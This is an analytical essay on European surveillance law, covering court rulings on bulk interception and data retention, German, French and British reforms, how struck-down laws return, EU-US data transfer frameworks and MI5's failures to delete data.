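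The court also said that the directive does not apply when an agency intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies. Only national law and the European Convention on Human Rights then limit what the agency may do. France's screening algorithms came under EU law because phone companies had to run them, but if a French agency ran the same program on signals it had picked up with its own antennas, the CJEU's conditions would not apply. Those conditions also do not cover most AI analysis, since an agency normally does it on its own computers with data it already has. The AI Act does not cover this analysis either, because it exempts systems used only for national security.

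Privacy International's win was also short-lived as a matter of EU law, which stopped applying in the United Kingdom less than three months later.

### Four stages and eight criteria

The Convention has no exception like Article 4, so states must justify even national security surveillance under it. The ECtHR is therefore the main European court for operations that agencies run themselves. On 25 May 2021 its Grand Chamber decided two cases on bulk interception. Big Brother Watch and others had brought one against the United Kingdom. Centrum för rättvisa, a Swedish legal foundation that feared the state was intercepting its emails, calls and faxes, had brought the other against Sweden.

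The judges described bulk interception as a process in four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and the metadata attached to them, and stores them briefly.
2. Software applies search terms, which the agencies call selectors, and discards most of the material.
3. Analysts examine what is left.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them with other countries.

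In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that bulk interception intrudes more on privacy at each successive stage, so the law must provide "end-to-end safeguards". An independent body must approve the operation at the outset, necessity and proportionality must be assessed at every stage, and independent bodies must supervise the operation and review it afterwards.

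Milford (2021), a barrister, writes that governments have wide discretion in choosing a type of interception but less in designing the safeguards. In *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden*, neither side disputed that the aims were legitimate, so the European Court of Human Rights examined the law's clarity and its safeguards. In considering whether a less intrusive measure would suffice, the court drew on a 2016 British review that concluded no alternative could replace bulk interception.

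The court then checked each country's law against eight criteria.

| What the law must set out | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for authorising bulk interception | Adequate | Adequate |
| When the agency may intercept a person's communications | Adequate | Adequate |
| How authorisation works | Failed: a minister signed the warrants, and applications did not list the categories of search terms | Adequate |
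| How staff select, examine and use the material | Failed: search terms linked to an individual needed no prior internal approval | Adequate |
| Precautions when sharing material | Adequate | Failed: no duty to consider people's privacy before sending material to foreign partners |
| Limits on duration and storage, and rules on deletion | Adequate | Failed: no clear rule on destroying material that contained no personal data |
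| Supervision by an independent authority | Adequate | Adequate |
| Independent review afterwards | Adequate | Failed: the inspectorate that handled complaints also had a role in operations, and it gave no reasoned decisions |

The table presents the test as slightly stricter than the court applied it, because the judges assess a system as a whole and a strong safeguard in one place can make up for a weak one elsewhere. Both countries still lost. The judgment against Britain was unanimous on this point, and the court also found too little protection for journalists' confidential material. The vote against Sweden was 15 to 2 (European Court of Human Rights, 2021), although a smaller panel had cleared the Swedish system three years earlier (Voorhoof, 2021, *Centrum för Rättvisa v. Sweden*).

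### A limit or a checklist?

Many privacy lawyers regarded these two victories as a defeat. Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque, one of the Grand Chamber judges, wrote separately that the court had opened the gates to an electronic Big Brother in Europe. The Cambridge University Press case note *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* lists the deficiencies the judges found but describes the ruling as highly permissive. Verfassungsblog's *Big Brother's Little, More Dangerous Brother* (2021) agrees with those who call the judgments a "grand normalization of mass surveillance".

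Critics object that none of the eight criteria limits how much a state may intercept. A state could intercept most of the traffic that crosses its borders and still satisfy all eight. Sweden could correct its three defects with a few amendments and go on intercepting as before. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) adds that the court no longer treats access to intercepted data as a separate interference. This is a loss for challengers, because the CJEU's approach requires a government to justify storage and access separately, whereas in Strasbourg it defends one continuous process.

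The list also has a gap concerning material requested from foreign services. In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion* (2021), Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak disagreed with the British judgment only on this point. The majority found the British rules on such requests adequate, although no independent body had to approve each request in advance. An agency that cannot get a warrant at home therefore has some reason to ask a partner abroad, though British law forbade using such requests to get around the domestic rules.

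The best defence of the checklist is that secrecy keeps courts from weighing bulk interception properly. Judges would need to know what the agencies had found with it and what they would have missed without it, and no agency will publish that. But anyone can read in a statute whether a minister or a judge signs the warrant. The European Court of Human Rights also says its role is not to prescribe an ideal model, because countries organise this work so differently.

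This defence is convincing for an international court that sees only what governments choose to show it. It is less convincing for national bodies such as the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which can read the secret files and could assess proportionality in a way the European Court of Human Rights cannot. Procedures also protect people only if the agencies follow them, and MI5 failed to do so for years.

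AI makes the checklist harder to apply at the second stage, when software sorts the messages. The judges assumed that software sorts messages and people understand them, so they wanted the strongest safeguards where an analyst starts to read. A language model can analyse the content of every message while sorting. Its instructions also need not look like a search term. British agencies failed the test because staff could search for a named person without internal approval. If an analyst asks a model to find anyone who seems to be helping a foreign army buy electronics, the answer may be a list of names even though the request named nobody. To preserve the safeguard, a court would have to require approval before analysts see such a list, or treat the request itself as aimed at individuals.

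### Foreigners and the BND

In May 2020, a year before the Grand Chamber's judgment, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on the same kind of surveillance and went further by holding that the Basic Law protects foreigners abroad. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists had challenged a 2016 law that let the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), the foreign intelligence service, monitor communications between foreigners outside Germany. The government argued that the Basic Law did not protect these people. The court held that German authorities must respect the secrecy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press wherever they act, so a reporter in another country can invoke both against the BND.

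The court permitted bulk surveillance, and it excused the BND from the usual requirement of specific grounds because the service gathers early warnings about foreign affairs. But the law had to limit how much traffic the BND could monitor, require it to filter out purely domestic messages, protect journalists and lawyers, and provide for oversight by a court-like body. Parliament passed a new BND law in 2021 and created the Independent Control Council to carry out this oversight.

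In an October 2024 decision on cyber threats, the court applied similar standards to an older power over communications between Germany and other countries. It found both the filtering of domestic messages and the independent oversight inadequate, and gave the legislature until the end of 2026 to fix the law. *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (Mihr, Jung and Härting, 2026), written for Reporters Without Borders, points out that earlier BND reforms had also produced unconstitutional rules.

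The Bundestag passed the bill on 13 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Namentliche Abstimmungen* (2026). The law goes beyond the court's instructions. It gives the domestic intelligence service AI-supported data analysis, biometric searches of images on the internet, and powers to sabotage weapons, block data flows and secretly enter homes, according to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, had asked for changes to the bill before the vote, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesrat fordert Änderungen am Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz* (2026).

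Ministers argue that Germany depends too heavily on its allies. Several planned attacks failed only because of decisive tips from foreign services, which Germany needed partly because its own services lacked the necessary powers, beck-aktuell reports. Nina Warken, the minister responsible for the BND, told the Bundestag that the reform would also strengthen oversight by moving it to the Independent Control Council (Hausding, 2026, *Bundestag reformiert das Nachrichtendienstrecht*). But Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner, wrote in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026) that the plans weakened independent supervision. The AfD and the Left Party warned of a new "secret police" (Rath, 2026, *BND und Verfassungsschutz*).

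The most detailed criticism is in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (Schantz, 2026). Schantz, a lawyer and former senior civil servant, wrote it at the request of GFF, which has sued over the BND's powers before. He examined the ministry's July draft, which the Bundestag amended before passing, so some of his objections may no longer apply.

One of them concerns the limit on volume. The draft lowered the share of traffic the BND may monitor from 30% to 15%, but measured it against the capacity of all networks rather than the traffic they carry. If a network can carry 100 terabits a second but usually carries 15, a cap of 15% of capacity would let the BND monitor everything on it. Schantz notes that even Germany's largest internet exchange rarely uses more than 15% of its capacity.

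The draft's AI rules were looser than those the constitutional court had set for the police. They allowed self-learning systems, personality profiles and predictions about individuals. They provided for little quality control beyond spot checks and did not require a person to verify what the software produced. The ministry argued that analysing data should not need stronger grounds than collecting them, because the power to collect would otherwise be pointless. The court had rejected that idea in 2023. It may accept a lower threshold for intelligence services than for the police, but in a 2020 case about a less intrusive kind of data mining, it still required a foreseeable event that was specific at least in kind.

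Schantz's strongest point is about the BND's new power under the reform to act on its findings, for example by shutting down the servers of state-backed hackers. The court had given the BND unusual freedom to collect information because the service could only observe and report. The government can answer that the new measures target foreign states, but the reform still removes one of the reasons for the court's leniency, and the judges may well reconsider how much freedom to collect they allow.

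The government knew of the risk. In *Es reicht nicht aus nur Informationen zu beschaffen* (2026), an interview published in February, Thorsten Frei, then head of the Chancellery, was asked about plans to store internet traffic for up to six months. He said the bill followed current case law but might enter areas the constitutional court had not yet settled.

### Emergency orders that never lapse

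The CJEU tried to keep the national security exception temporary for data held by phone companies by requiring each retention order to respond to a genuine threat and have an end date. France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, applied this rule on 21 April 2021. It refused the government's request to declare that the CJEU had exceeded its powers, but reserved the right to set EU law aside if that law left constitutional aims such as preventing terrorism without effective protection.

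The Conseil d'État upheld general retention without needing to use that right. It accepted that the terrorist threat justified storing everyone's data, but told the government to reassess the threat regularly. It also ordered an end to general retention for ordinary crime-fighting, yet allowed investigators of serious crime to freeze records that companies were holding for national security. One day later, the Belgian Constitutional Court applied the same CJEU ruling and annulled the core of Belgium's law.

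Since then the French prime minister has ordered retention by decree, for one year at a time. The first decree dates from October 2021, and the government had renewed it three times by the end of 2024. Denmark's justice minister issued a similar one-year order in March 2022 and had renewed it twice by then. In Ireland a High Court judge makes the order at the justice minister's request. The first took effect in June 2023, and the courts have renewed it since. None of the three countries appears to have let an order lapse.

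A minister who lets a data-retention order expire will be blamed if an attack follows, but will not lose office for renewing it. Renewal requires only a foreseeable threat, and some terrorist threat is nearly always foreseeable. Because each one-year order is renewed and companies keep the data for a year, the state can always obtain the last twelve months of records, as it could under the laws the CJEU rejected.

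Governments can fairly say the threat has been real throughout, since France in particular has suffered repeated attacks. But because the exception depends on a threat, someone needs to check whether that threat has changed. Courts could make the test stricter with each renewal, for example by requiring the government to show which investigations used the stored records in the past year and whether targeted storage would have been enough.

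### France's algorithms

The French screening algorithms have followed a similar path, but with a setback. Parliament introduced them in 2015 as an experiment limited to terrorism, and the first began running only in 2017. In 2021 Parliament made them permanent and let them process full web addresses as well as traffic data. A 2024 law extended them, again as an experiment, to foreign interference and threats to national defence.

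In 2025 the French Parliament tried to extend the algorithms to organised crime and drug trafficking. The Constitutional Council, which had accepted the original algorithms ten years earlier, struck down the extension on 12 June. Web addresses were a large part of the problem. Knowing that a phone connected to a news site reveals little, but the full address can identify the article, which comes close to revealing the content of what someone read.

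The decision shows that a court can stop an expansion before it begins, but only under favourable conditions. Members of parliament had referred the law, so nobody had to prove that an algorithm had scanned them. The judges could also object to a specific feature, the inclusion of web addresses. If the next bill leaves them out, the council will have to decide whether screening the whole population's traffic data for signs of drug trafficking is acceptable in itself. The CJEU's 2020 conditions would rule it out, but the council does not apply EU law.

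### Britain's lighter rules for bulk datasets

British intelligence agencies use bulk personal datasets to build AI. These datasets contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needs a warrant to keep and search one. Both a minister and a judicial commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must approve the warrant.

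The agencies complained that this applied equally to a stolen passenger list and a collection of news articles. They argued that they needed large amounts of text, speech and images to train machine learning models, and that companies and universities could use the same public material without asking anyone. David Anderson, whose 2016 review the Strasbourg judges had drawn on, largely agreed with the agencies in a 2023 report to the government.

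Parliament changed the law in April 2024 so that the head of an agency can authorise the use of a dataset without a minister's warrant if people have a low expectation of privacy in it, or none. A judicial commissioner approves whole categories of such datasets for a year at a time, and an agency can then add a dataset to an approved category without going back to the commissioner. To decide whether the expectation of privacy is low, the agency considers factors such as how sensitive the data are, whether the people concerned made them public and how widely others already use them.

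The agencies have a good case for avoiding full warrants for some datasets. Training a model on published novels so that it learns Farsi harms nobody's privacy, and requiring a full warrant for each novel would waste a judge's time. But the legal test applies to the dataset, and AI changes what someone can do with it. The Reddit users whom Lermen and colleagues identified had published their comments themselves, so an agency could argue that they expected little privacy. Many of them, though, presumably relied on anonymity.

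A rule based on how the data is used would fit better. Training a translation model on public posts could go through the lighter procedure, while searching the same posts for a person, or trying to identify who wrote them, would require a warrant. Even under this rule, an agency that deletes a dataset when its authorisation ends may still hold some of the information in the model, because a model can reproduce parts of its training data.

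## What courts order, and how annulled laws return

Records, software and the results of old searches can all remain after a court strikes down a surveillance law, just as an intelligence agency that deletes a dataset can retain some of its value by keeping a model trained on it. How much survives the ruling depends first on the remedy the judges choose.

### What each remedy leaves running

A court that declares a law void treats it as though it had never been valid. When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voided the country's first data retention law in 2010, phone companies had to delete the data they had stored, according to IFEX, a network of free expression groups. Deletion works well for stored records because a company knows where they are, but it would work less well for analysis. If software has connected a witness to a drugs inquiry and an officer has written the connection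 into a new file, voiding the law does not remove it from that file. Patterns that a model has learned from the data are even harder to remove.

Judges sometimes leave an unlawful power in force until a deadline because they think ending it immediately would do more harm. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the legislature 15 months to rewrite the rules on sharing domestic intelligence data, and gave the state of Hesse seven and a half months to fix its clause on police data analysis. In both cases it set conditions for the interim. In November 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the intelligence service's interception of cable and radio traffic breached the Swiss constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, but it reportedly allowed five years to fix the breaches.

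Software can change a lot in five years, and GPT-3 was only a few months old five years before the Swiss ruling. If a court sets a deadline without conditions, an agency's surveillance power can keep growing until the deadline. Conditions on which data the agency may use, and for what purposes, still apply as the software improves.

When a statute conflicts with EU law, national courts must refuse to apply it, which lawyers call disapplication. The text stays in the statute book until parliament repeals it. A disapplied rule could in principle apply again if EU law changed, whereas parliament would have to vote to restore a void one.

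National courts also may not grant the government extra time. Before annulling the 2016 retention law, the Belgian Constitutional Court asked the CJEU whether it could keep the law's effects temporarily so that investigators could go on using the stored data. In *La Quadrature du Net I*, the CJEU ruled that it could not. Only the CJEU may let a national rule that breaches EU law keep its effects temporarily, and only in the judgment that interprets the EU rule. Otherwise EU law would start to apply on different dates in different countries. The Belgian court therefore annulled the core of the law without a transition period.

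British judges had given the government more time before that ruling. In July 2015 the High Court disapplied part of the emergency retention act of 2014 but suspended the order until the end of March 2016. In April 2018 it found fault with the next act and gave ministers six months to amend it. German judges can still allow time for changes when they apply the Basic Law. A government that expects to lose therefore has a reason to prefer losing under its own constitution, since a national court may then leave the surveillance power in force.

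Courts can also exclude evidence that police obtained under a law that is itself unlawful, but they seldom have to. The CJEU leaves admissibility mainly to national law. It requires courts to exclude evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively, it comes from a technical field the judges do not know, and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict. Phone records rarely meet all three conditions, because a defendant can say where the phone was and why. In July 2024, the Irish Supreme Court rejected Graham Dwyer's final appeal against his murder conviction, although his case had led to the CJEU's 2022 ruling against Ireland.

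A match from software that nobody can explain would fit the CJEU's description much better. If national courts applied the rule to such matches, police would have a strong reason to buy tools that show their sources. So far, the rule has mostly let governments keep convictions after courts strike down the surveillance law.

### What came back, and in what form

The table covers laws that a court struck down and a legislature then replaced.

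| Power | Struck down | Replacement | What became narrower | What stayed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German data retention, 2007 law | March 2010 | 2015 law | Storage for ten weeks, or four for locations, instead of six months | Storage of nearly everyone's traffic data | Never enforced; a court ruled it inapplicable in August 2023 |
| Belgian data retention, 2013 law | June 2015 | 2016 law | Rules on access | Storage of everyone's data for 12 months | Annulled in April 2021 |
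| Belgian data retention, 2016 law | April 2021 | 2022 law | Storage by geographical zone | Zones that may cover all or much of the country | In force; CJEU ruling on other parts pending |
| British data retention, 2014 act | July 2015, with the order suspended | 2016 act, amended in 2018 | No access for minor crime; independent approval of most police requests | Ministers' power to order storage for up to 12 months | In force |
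| Portuguese data retention, 2008 law | April 2022 | 2024 law | Traffic and location data kept only if Supreme Court judges approve | Storage of everyone's IP addresses and customer details for a year | In force |
| Austrian police spyware, 2018 law | December 2019 | 2025 law | Use only by the domestic intelligence service, against threats such as terrorism and espionage | Secretly installed software that reads encrypted messages | Passed in July 2025; officials expected first use in 2027 |
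| Police data analysis in Hesse (2018) and Hamburg (2019) | February 2023 | Revised clauses, Hesse's from July 2023 | Conditions for running an analysis | Automated linking of separate police databases | Both states have revised their laws; complaint against Hesse's pending |

In 2023, Portugal's parliament passed a bill that cut the storage of everyone's traffic data from a year to three months. The president sent it to the Constitutional Court before signing it, and the judges rejected it that December because it still covered people with no link to any crime. Two months later, parliament passed a law without general storage of traffic data. Review before signing saved years, because nobody had to wait for the bill to take effect and then find a complainant.

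The next table shows the total time each power was available up to 5 December 2026. For Hesse, the total includes the months when the police worked under the court's conditions.

| Power | In force | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| German data retention | 2 years 2 months | 16 years 9 months |
| Belgian data retention | Almost 11 years, under three laws | About 2½ years, in two gaps |
| British data retention, from the 2014 act | Almost 12½ years | None |
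| Portuguese retention of everyone's traffic and location data | More than 12½ years | More than 4½ years |
| Austrian spyware | Not before the ruling | 5 years 7 months, until the new law passed |
| Hesse's police analysis | 8 years 5 months | None |

The two powers that continued without a gap were those that judges left in force while the legislature worked on a replacement. This remedy is probably not the only reason, because courts grant time for powers that the authorities already rely on, and governments repair those fastest in any case. Belgium twice lost its retention law without a transition period, and had a new one within 14 months the first time and 16 months the second. Hamburg's clause had been in force for more than three years when the court declared it void, but the police had never used it, so the ruling took nothing away from them in practice.

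### Countries that did without

Annulled laws are not always replaced. González Vidal and Mildebrath name Austria, Romania, Slovenia and the Netherlands as EU countries that currently have no general retention law for criminal investigations. Police there use data that companies keep for business purposes, or orders to preserve specific records.

Courts ended data retention in all four countries. The Austrian, Romanian and Slovenian constitutional courts struck down their laws in the summer of 2014, soon after the CJEU's ruling on the EU directive, and a court in The Hague disapplied the Dutch law in March 2015. Romania had already had one retention law struck down in 2009 and had passed another in 2012. Since the 2014 ruling, it has had no general storage duty for more than 12 years.

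Of these four countries and Germany, Belgium, Britain and Portugal, only Belgium and Britain now have a law that lets the state require the storage of most people's traffic and location data to fight crime, and Belgium disputes that its law is general. By that count, courts have had more lasting success against retention than one would expect from the number of new bills.

A court struck down a law in each of the eight countries, so they are not a random sample. Elsewhere, old laws have continued. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite Italy, where companies in effect keep traffic data for 72 months for certain serious crimes. Not all four governments have accepted the result, either. The Netherlands now strongly supports an EU-wide retention law, which would settle its domestic legal problem.

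### Sixteen years without retention in Germany

Germany's first data retention law took effect on 1 January 2008. It made companies keep virtually all traffic data for six months without specific grounds, as the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Data retention in its present form is unconstitutional* (2010) explains. EDRi's *German Federal Constitutional Court rejects data retention law* (2010) reports that 35,000 people had joined a constitutional complaint the day before the law took effect, more than in any previous case. One of them, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger of the liberal FDP, had become justice minister by the time the court ruled in her favour.

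She then blocked a new law, although the EU directive still required one. The European Commission sued Germany in 2012 and asked for a fine of about €315,000 a day. The case lost its basis in 2014, when the CJEU declared the directive itself invalid.

The FDP had left the government by then, and in 2015 a coalition of Christian and Social Democrats passed the second law. It required companies to start storing data on 1 July 2017. Days before, an appeal court sided with the internet provider SpaceNet, and the telecoms regulator announced that it would not enforce the duty. In a statement, the German detectives' union counts eight years of "de facto" suspension from that point (BDK, 2025).

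The Federal Administrative Court referred SpaceNet's case to the EU Court of Justice in September 2019, received the answer three years later, and ruled in August 2023 that the storage duty was inapplicable (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023). People who had complained to the constitutional court about the same law declared their case settled in May 2023, before that ruling, arguing that most of the rules they had challenged breached EU law and could not be applied. The constitutional court closed their case that December and ordered the state to pay their expenses, without examining whether the law was constitutional (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2023). It has therefore never ruled on whether the law met the court's 2010 conditions.

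Coalition politics explains part of the long gap, because a court's judgment lasts longer when someone in government is content with it. Stein (2025) notes in *IP-Adressen auf Vorrat* that the next government to include the FDP, from 2021 to 2024, could not agree on a replacement either. The party was in power for almost seven of the years since the 2010 ruling.

Germany's current coalition of Christian and Social Democrats agreed to bring back part of data retention, and its cabinet adopted a bill on 22 April 2026. According to Gleiss Lutz's *German Government’s draft bill on IP address retention in criminal proceedings*, providers would have to keep each customer's IP address for three months, along with the times of its use to the second, identifiers for the connection and the user, and port numbers where needed. They would not keep locations, content or the addresses that customers visit.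 The bill also introduces quick freeze for other traffic data, initially for up to three months and only for people with a personal or geographical link to an offence.

This is a small fraction of what the 2007 law covered, but the conditions for using it are loose. Investigators would need only an initial suspicion of a crime to learn who was behind an address. The Piratenpartei points out that the bill has no list of offences and requires no judge's approval, and that intelligence services could also make requests.

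The government justifies these choices with case law. Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer IP-Adressspeicherung* (2026) cites the CJEU's 2024 ruling on file-sharing and the paragraph of the 2010 judgment that treats storing only IP addresses as much less serious than storing nearly all traffic data. It adds that without the addresses, police would turn to searches of the open internet, which can also catch innocent people and are sometimes more intrusive.

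The three-month storage period is the weakest part of the case for retaining IP addresses. The Federal Criminal Police Office analysed about 66,000 tips on child abuse images. According to figures quoted by the Pirate Party, storing the data for 14 days would have let police trace about 85% of the tips to a connection, and 26 days about 90%. Longer storage could therefore add at most about 10 percentage points. The German government replies that other crimes often come to light later, which is plausible. But the German states could not say how many more investigations would have used an IP address if three months' data had existed, and nobody keeps statistics on it. Niko Härting of the German Bar Association told the Bundestag that the three-month figure was arbitrary.

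Better evidence may not become available after the law passes either. The government has ruled out an expiry date and considers a separate evaluation unnecessary. The bill would require the authorities to count quick-freeze orders and cell tower searches, in which police obtain all of a tower's traffic data, but these are different measures.

The bill would also reverse a court decision on those cell tower searches. In January 2024 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that existing law did not allow them for every offence of considerable significance. Prosecutors had mostly assumed that it did, and the federal government wants to restore the earlier practice. Parliament can change the wording because the court was interpreting the statute, not the constitution.

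Gleiss Lutz expected the law to take effect before the end of 2026. If it does, it will repeal the 2015 rules, which have been on the statute book for 11 years but never enforced.

### From two police analysis laws to many

The 2023 judgment struck down laws in two states. Bäuerle describes a wave of state and federal legislation that followed. Bavaria passed its own law, North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its existing one, and Baden-Württemberg and Saxony-Anhalt drafted theirs in 2025. In April 2026, GFF commented on federal drafts covering the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and criminal investigations generally. Those federal powers were still only planned when GFF launched its end-of-year appeal.

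None of this contradicts the judgment, in which the court explained how legislatures could write a lawful surveillance power. It is useful to compare the limits the court offered with those the legislatures adopted.

Hesse used the idea of a sliding scale. The 2023 version of its law sets different conditions for different kinds of analysis, which improves on the single vague formula in the 2018 version.

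The main gap concerns who sets the limits. The court wanted the statute itself to set the main ones whenever it lowers the level of danger required, but GFF argues that Hesse left essential rules to the police. The police can then change those rules without a legislative vote, and doing so does not restart the one-year period for challenging a statute.

Bergemann and Kinz found that legislatures neglect the simplest limit, which is to keep some databases out of the platform. The police would give up the most under that limit. They give up less under higher thresholds, because officers can often describe a case so that it meets the threshold, and the platform itself stays the same.

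The federal bill does not say which technologies the government may use, which leaves it free to buy language models, as it expects to do. But the court applies its lower threshold only to laws that exclude self-learning systems, so the government would have to give up that freedom for the bill to qualify.

The court may settle some of this when it rules on two complaints, one filed in June 2024 against Hesse's revised law and one filed in July 2025 against Bavaria's. It has sent the Hesse complaint to the other parties, according to GFF. If the Hesse case takes as long as the first one did, a judgment would come around the beginning of 2028, when the revised clause will have been in use for about four and a half years.

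### The retention law that Brussels has not yet proposed

A new EU law could change the position of every country in the tables at once. The European Commission planned to finish its impact assessment in the first quarter of 2026 and suggested that a proposal could follow by the end of June. González Vidal and Mildebrath found that the assessment's results had not appeared and that the law's prospects had become less certain because at least one influential member state had reservations.

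Most EU governments want more data retention than the CJEU has allowed. heise online's *Data Retention* describes a November 2025 paper in which Denmark, then chair of the Council of the EU, summarised their wishes. Most asked for a year's storage, with six months as the minimum and freedom for states to go further. They wanted the law to include traffic and location data and to cover services such as WhatsApp and Signal, since only 3% of messages now travel as SMS or MMS. Some governments argued that only location data could help find missing people, which would justify storage on grounds other than fighting crime.

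According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, member states suggested replacing targeted retention with a system graded by type of data and length of storage, with strict rules on access and security. Some authorities call their national laws targeted because they limit the storage period. The CJEU has already rejected both ideas.

This is the background to the call to "reassess" proportionality in light of new technology. The EU legislature can replace the ePrivacy Directive, but it cannot override the Charter, which has the same legal rank as the treaties. Only the judges can reassess what the Charter requires. If the legislature passed a law along the lines of the Danish paper, it would therefore be asking the CJEU to change its position. That may have some chance of success, since the court changed its position on IP addresses and Szpunar has now proposed that it do the same for other data.

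As a fallback, governments would like to take data retention for national security out of EU law altogether. Mildebrath and González Vidal doubt that this would fully work, because the CJEU might still review national schemes that restrict freedoms in the EU treaties, and the Strasbourg court would keep its jurisdiction.

New technology could also support stricter limits on storage. Easier analysis makes the same records more revealing, so a fair reassessment would have to count this against storage and new forms of crime in its favour. The debate has focused on which data companies should keep. The parliamentary briefing mentions rules on automated processing of those data only as something the EU might "possibly" need.

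### Three agreements on data transfers to the United States

The EU has been through a similar cycle over US government surveillance. Companies may send personal data outside the EU freely only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects the data adequately. The Commission has made three such decisions for American companies that promise to follow certain rules.

| Decision | In force | Outcome | Main change from the version before |
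|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | Invalid (*Schrems I*) | – |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | Invalid (*Schrems II*) | US promises to limit surveillance; an ombudsperson for complaints |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | Upheld by the EU's General Court in September 2025; appeal lodged | US intelligence must be necessary and proportionate; a review court for complaints |

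Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer, began the cases that ended the first two EU-US data transfer frameworks. In 2015 the CJEU objected that American agencies could have generalised access to Europeans' communications and that Europeans had no legal remedy. In 2020 it found that US law still did not limit bulk surveillance to what was strictly necessary, and that an ombudsperson inside the State Department was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies.

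The CJEU gave no transition period in either ruling. Transfers continued because companies switched to standard contracts, which the court allowed if they really protected the data. The gap between agreements lasted nine months after the first ruling and three years after the second. Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023 for transfers under such contracts, seven weeks before the new framework made the transfers lawful again.

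Each version answered the court's objections more fully than the last. The review court created for the third version can order an agency to delete data, which the ombudsperson could not reliably do. But its members sit within the executive branch, and the safeguards come from a presidential order that a president can withdraw. In April 2024, Congress renewed the main statute behind the surveillance and widened the range of companies that must assist with it.

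Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third decision. The General Court dismissed his case and judged the framework by the facts of July 2023, when the Commission adopted it. The court therefore did not consider that in January 2025 President Trump had removed the Democratic members of the board that oversees part of the system, leaving the board with too few members to make decisions. Latombe has appealed to the CJEU.

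The series shows how little a court can do about a government outside its jurisdiction. The CJEU could make data transfers to the United States harder, and the prospect of losing them led the American government to offer more each time. But the court could not make Congress amend the statute, so the concessions took the form of presidential orders and complaint procedures, which are easier to grant and withdraw than legislation.

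### Dialogue, defiance or drafting to the limit

Legislators often describe re-enacting an annulled law as dialogue with the courts. The Canadian scholars Peter Hogg and Allison Bushell popularized this idea in 1997, arguing that a court that strikes down a law usually leaves parliament room to pursue the same aim by milder means. On this view, a new law is a sign that review works. Belgium's ministers took this view in 2021, when they said the court had clarified the conditions.

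Portugal is the best example of this dialogue. Its parliament tried a shorter storage period, lost in court, and then gave up general storage of traffic data. Britain also fixed particular defects after 2018. But dialogue should produce laws that survive the next review, and Belgium's second law, Germany's second law and Privacy Shield did not. Each failed largely for a fault the CJEU had already found in the previous version.

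A blunter explanation for those failures is defiance. In May 2016, Belgium passed a law requiring everyone's data to be kept for 12 months, after losing in court over exactly such a duty. Calling this defiance is partly unfair, though, because the CJEU did not make clear until that December that good access rules could never save general retention. France is a stronger example. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite the scholar L. M. Landerer, who writes that France is "creatively exploiting" the national security exception, with prosecutors affirming a national security threat continuously since 1994. But French courts accepted the practice, so the government could say it was following the law as its own judges read it.

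The texts better fit a third explanation, that government lawyers read a judgment for what it still permits and draft a law that goes that far. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Mindestspeicherung von IP-Adressen* (2024) openly called for a storage duty that uses the room available. By its title, that bill was limited to serious crime. The federal government's 2026 bill drops that restriction because the CJEU no longer insists on it. Portugal's 2024 law also provides for storing everyone's IP addresses, the one kind of traffic data for which the court had made an exception.

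Drafting a law to go as far as courts allow is legitimate, and a government that respects courts would do it. But the limit can change. In August 2023 the Federal Administrative Court rejected even the IP address part of Germany's old law because it was not confined to serious crime and threats to security. Eight months later the CJEU ruled that storing IP addresses to fight any crime could be lawful if the data were kept strictly separate. The new bill also lacks the restriction whose absence helped to defeat the old law, but it may now survive a court challenge.

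Comparing statutes also understates how much surveillance power the state regains. When legislatures rewrote these laws, they mostly narrowed what judges had measured: the storage period, the types of record and the list of crimes. None of the retention laws in the tables limits what software may do with the records once the police have them. Even if a 2026 law covers less data than its 2007 predecessor, investigators can learn more about the people in that data if they can load it into a platform that did not exist in 2007.

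## Whether governments and agencies obey

A rewritten law limits a surveillance platform only if the people who run it follow the law, and courts rarely find out whether they do. The most detailed public account of a failure to comply comes from Britain, where the campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International took MI5 to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal for keeping data it should have deleted.

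### What MI5 knew and what it reported

MI5 must delete material obtained under a warrant once it no longer needs it for an authorised purpose. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *(1) Liberty, (2) Privacy International* (2023) found that from late 2014 the agency had seriously failed to do this in a system it used to store and analyse such material. The judgment uses internal papers to reconstruct what MI5 knew and what it told its overseers.

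| Date | What MI5's papers recorded | What its overseers heard or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | MI5 keeps "a vast amount of data" that it does not need | The commissioner for interception inspects MI5 and finds a good level of compliance |
| January 2016 | Some data may be in "ungoverned spaces" | MI5 does not tell the commissioner |
| March 2017 | MI5 could not assure outsiders that it handles information lawfully | The Home Office learns of a "very high" risk of non-compliance and does not ask for details |
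| October 2018 | Board members learn that the system does not handle data lawfully | MI5 tells the Home Office it need not brief the commissioner, because the risk has moved from red to amber |
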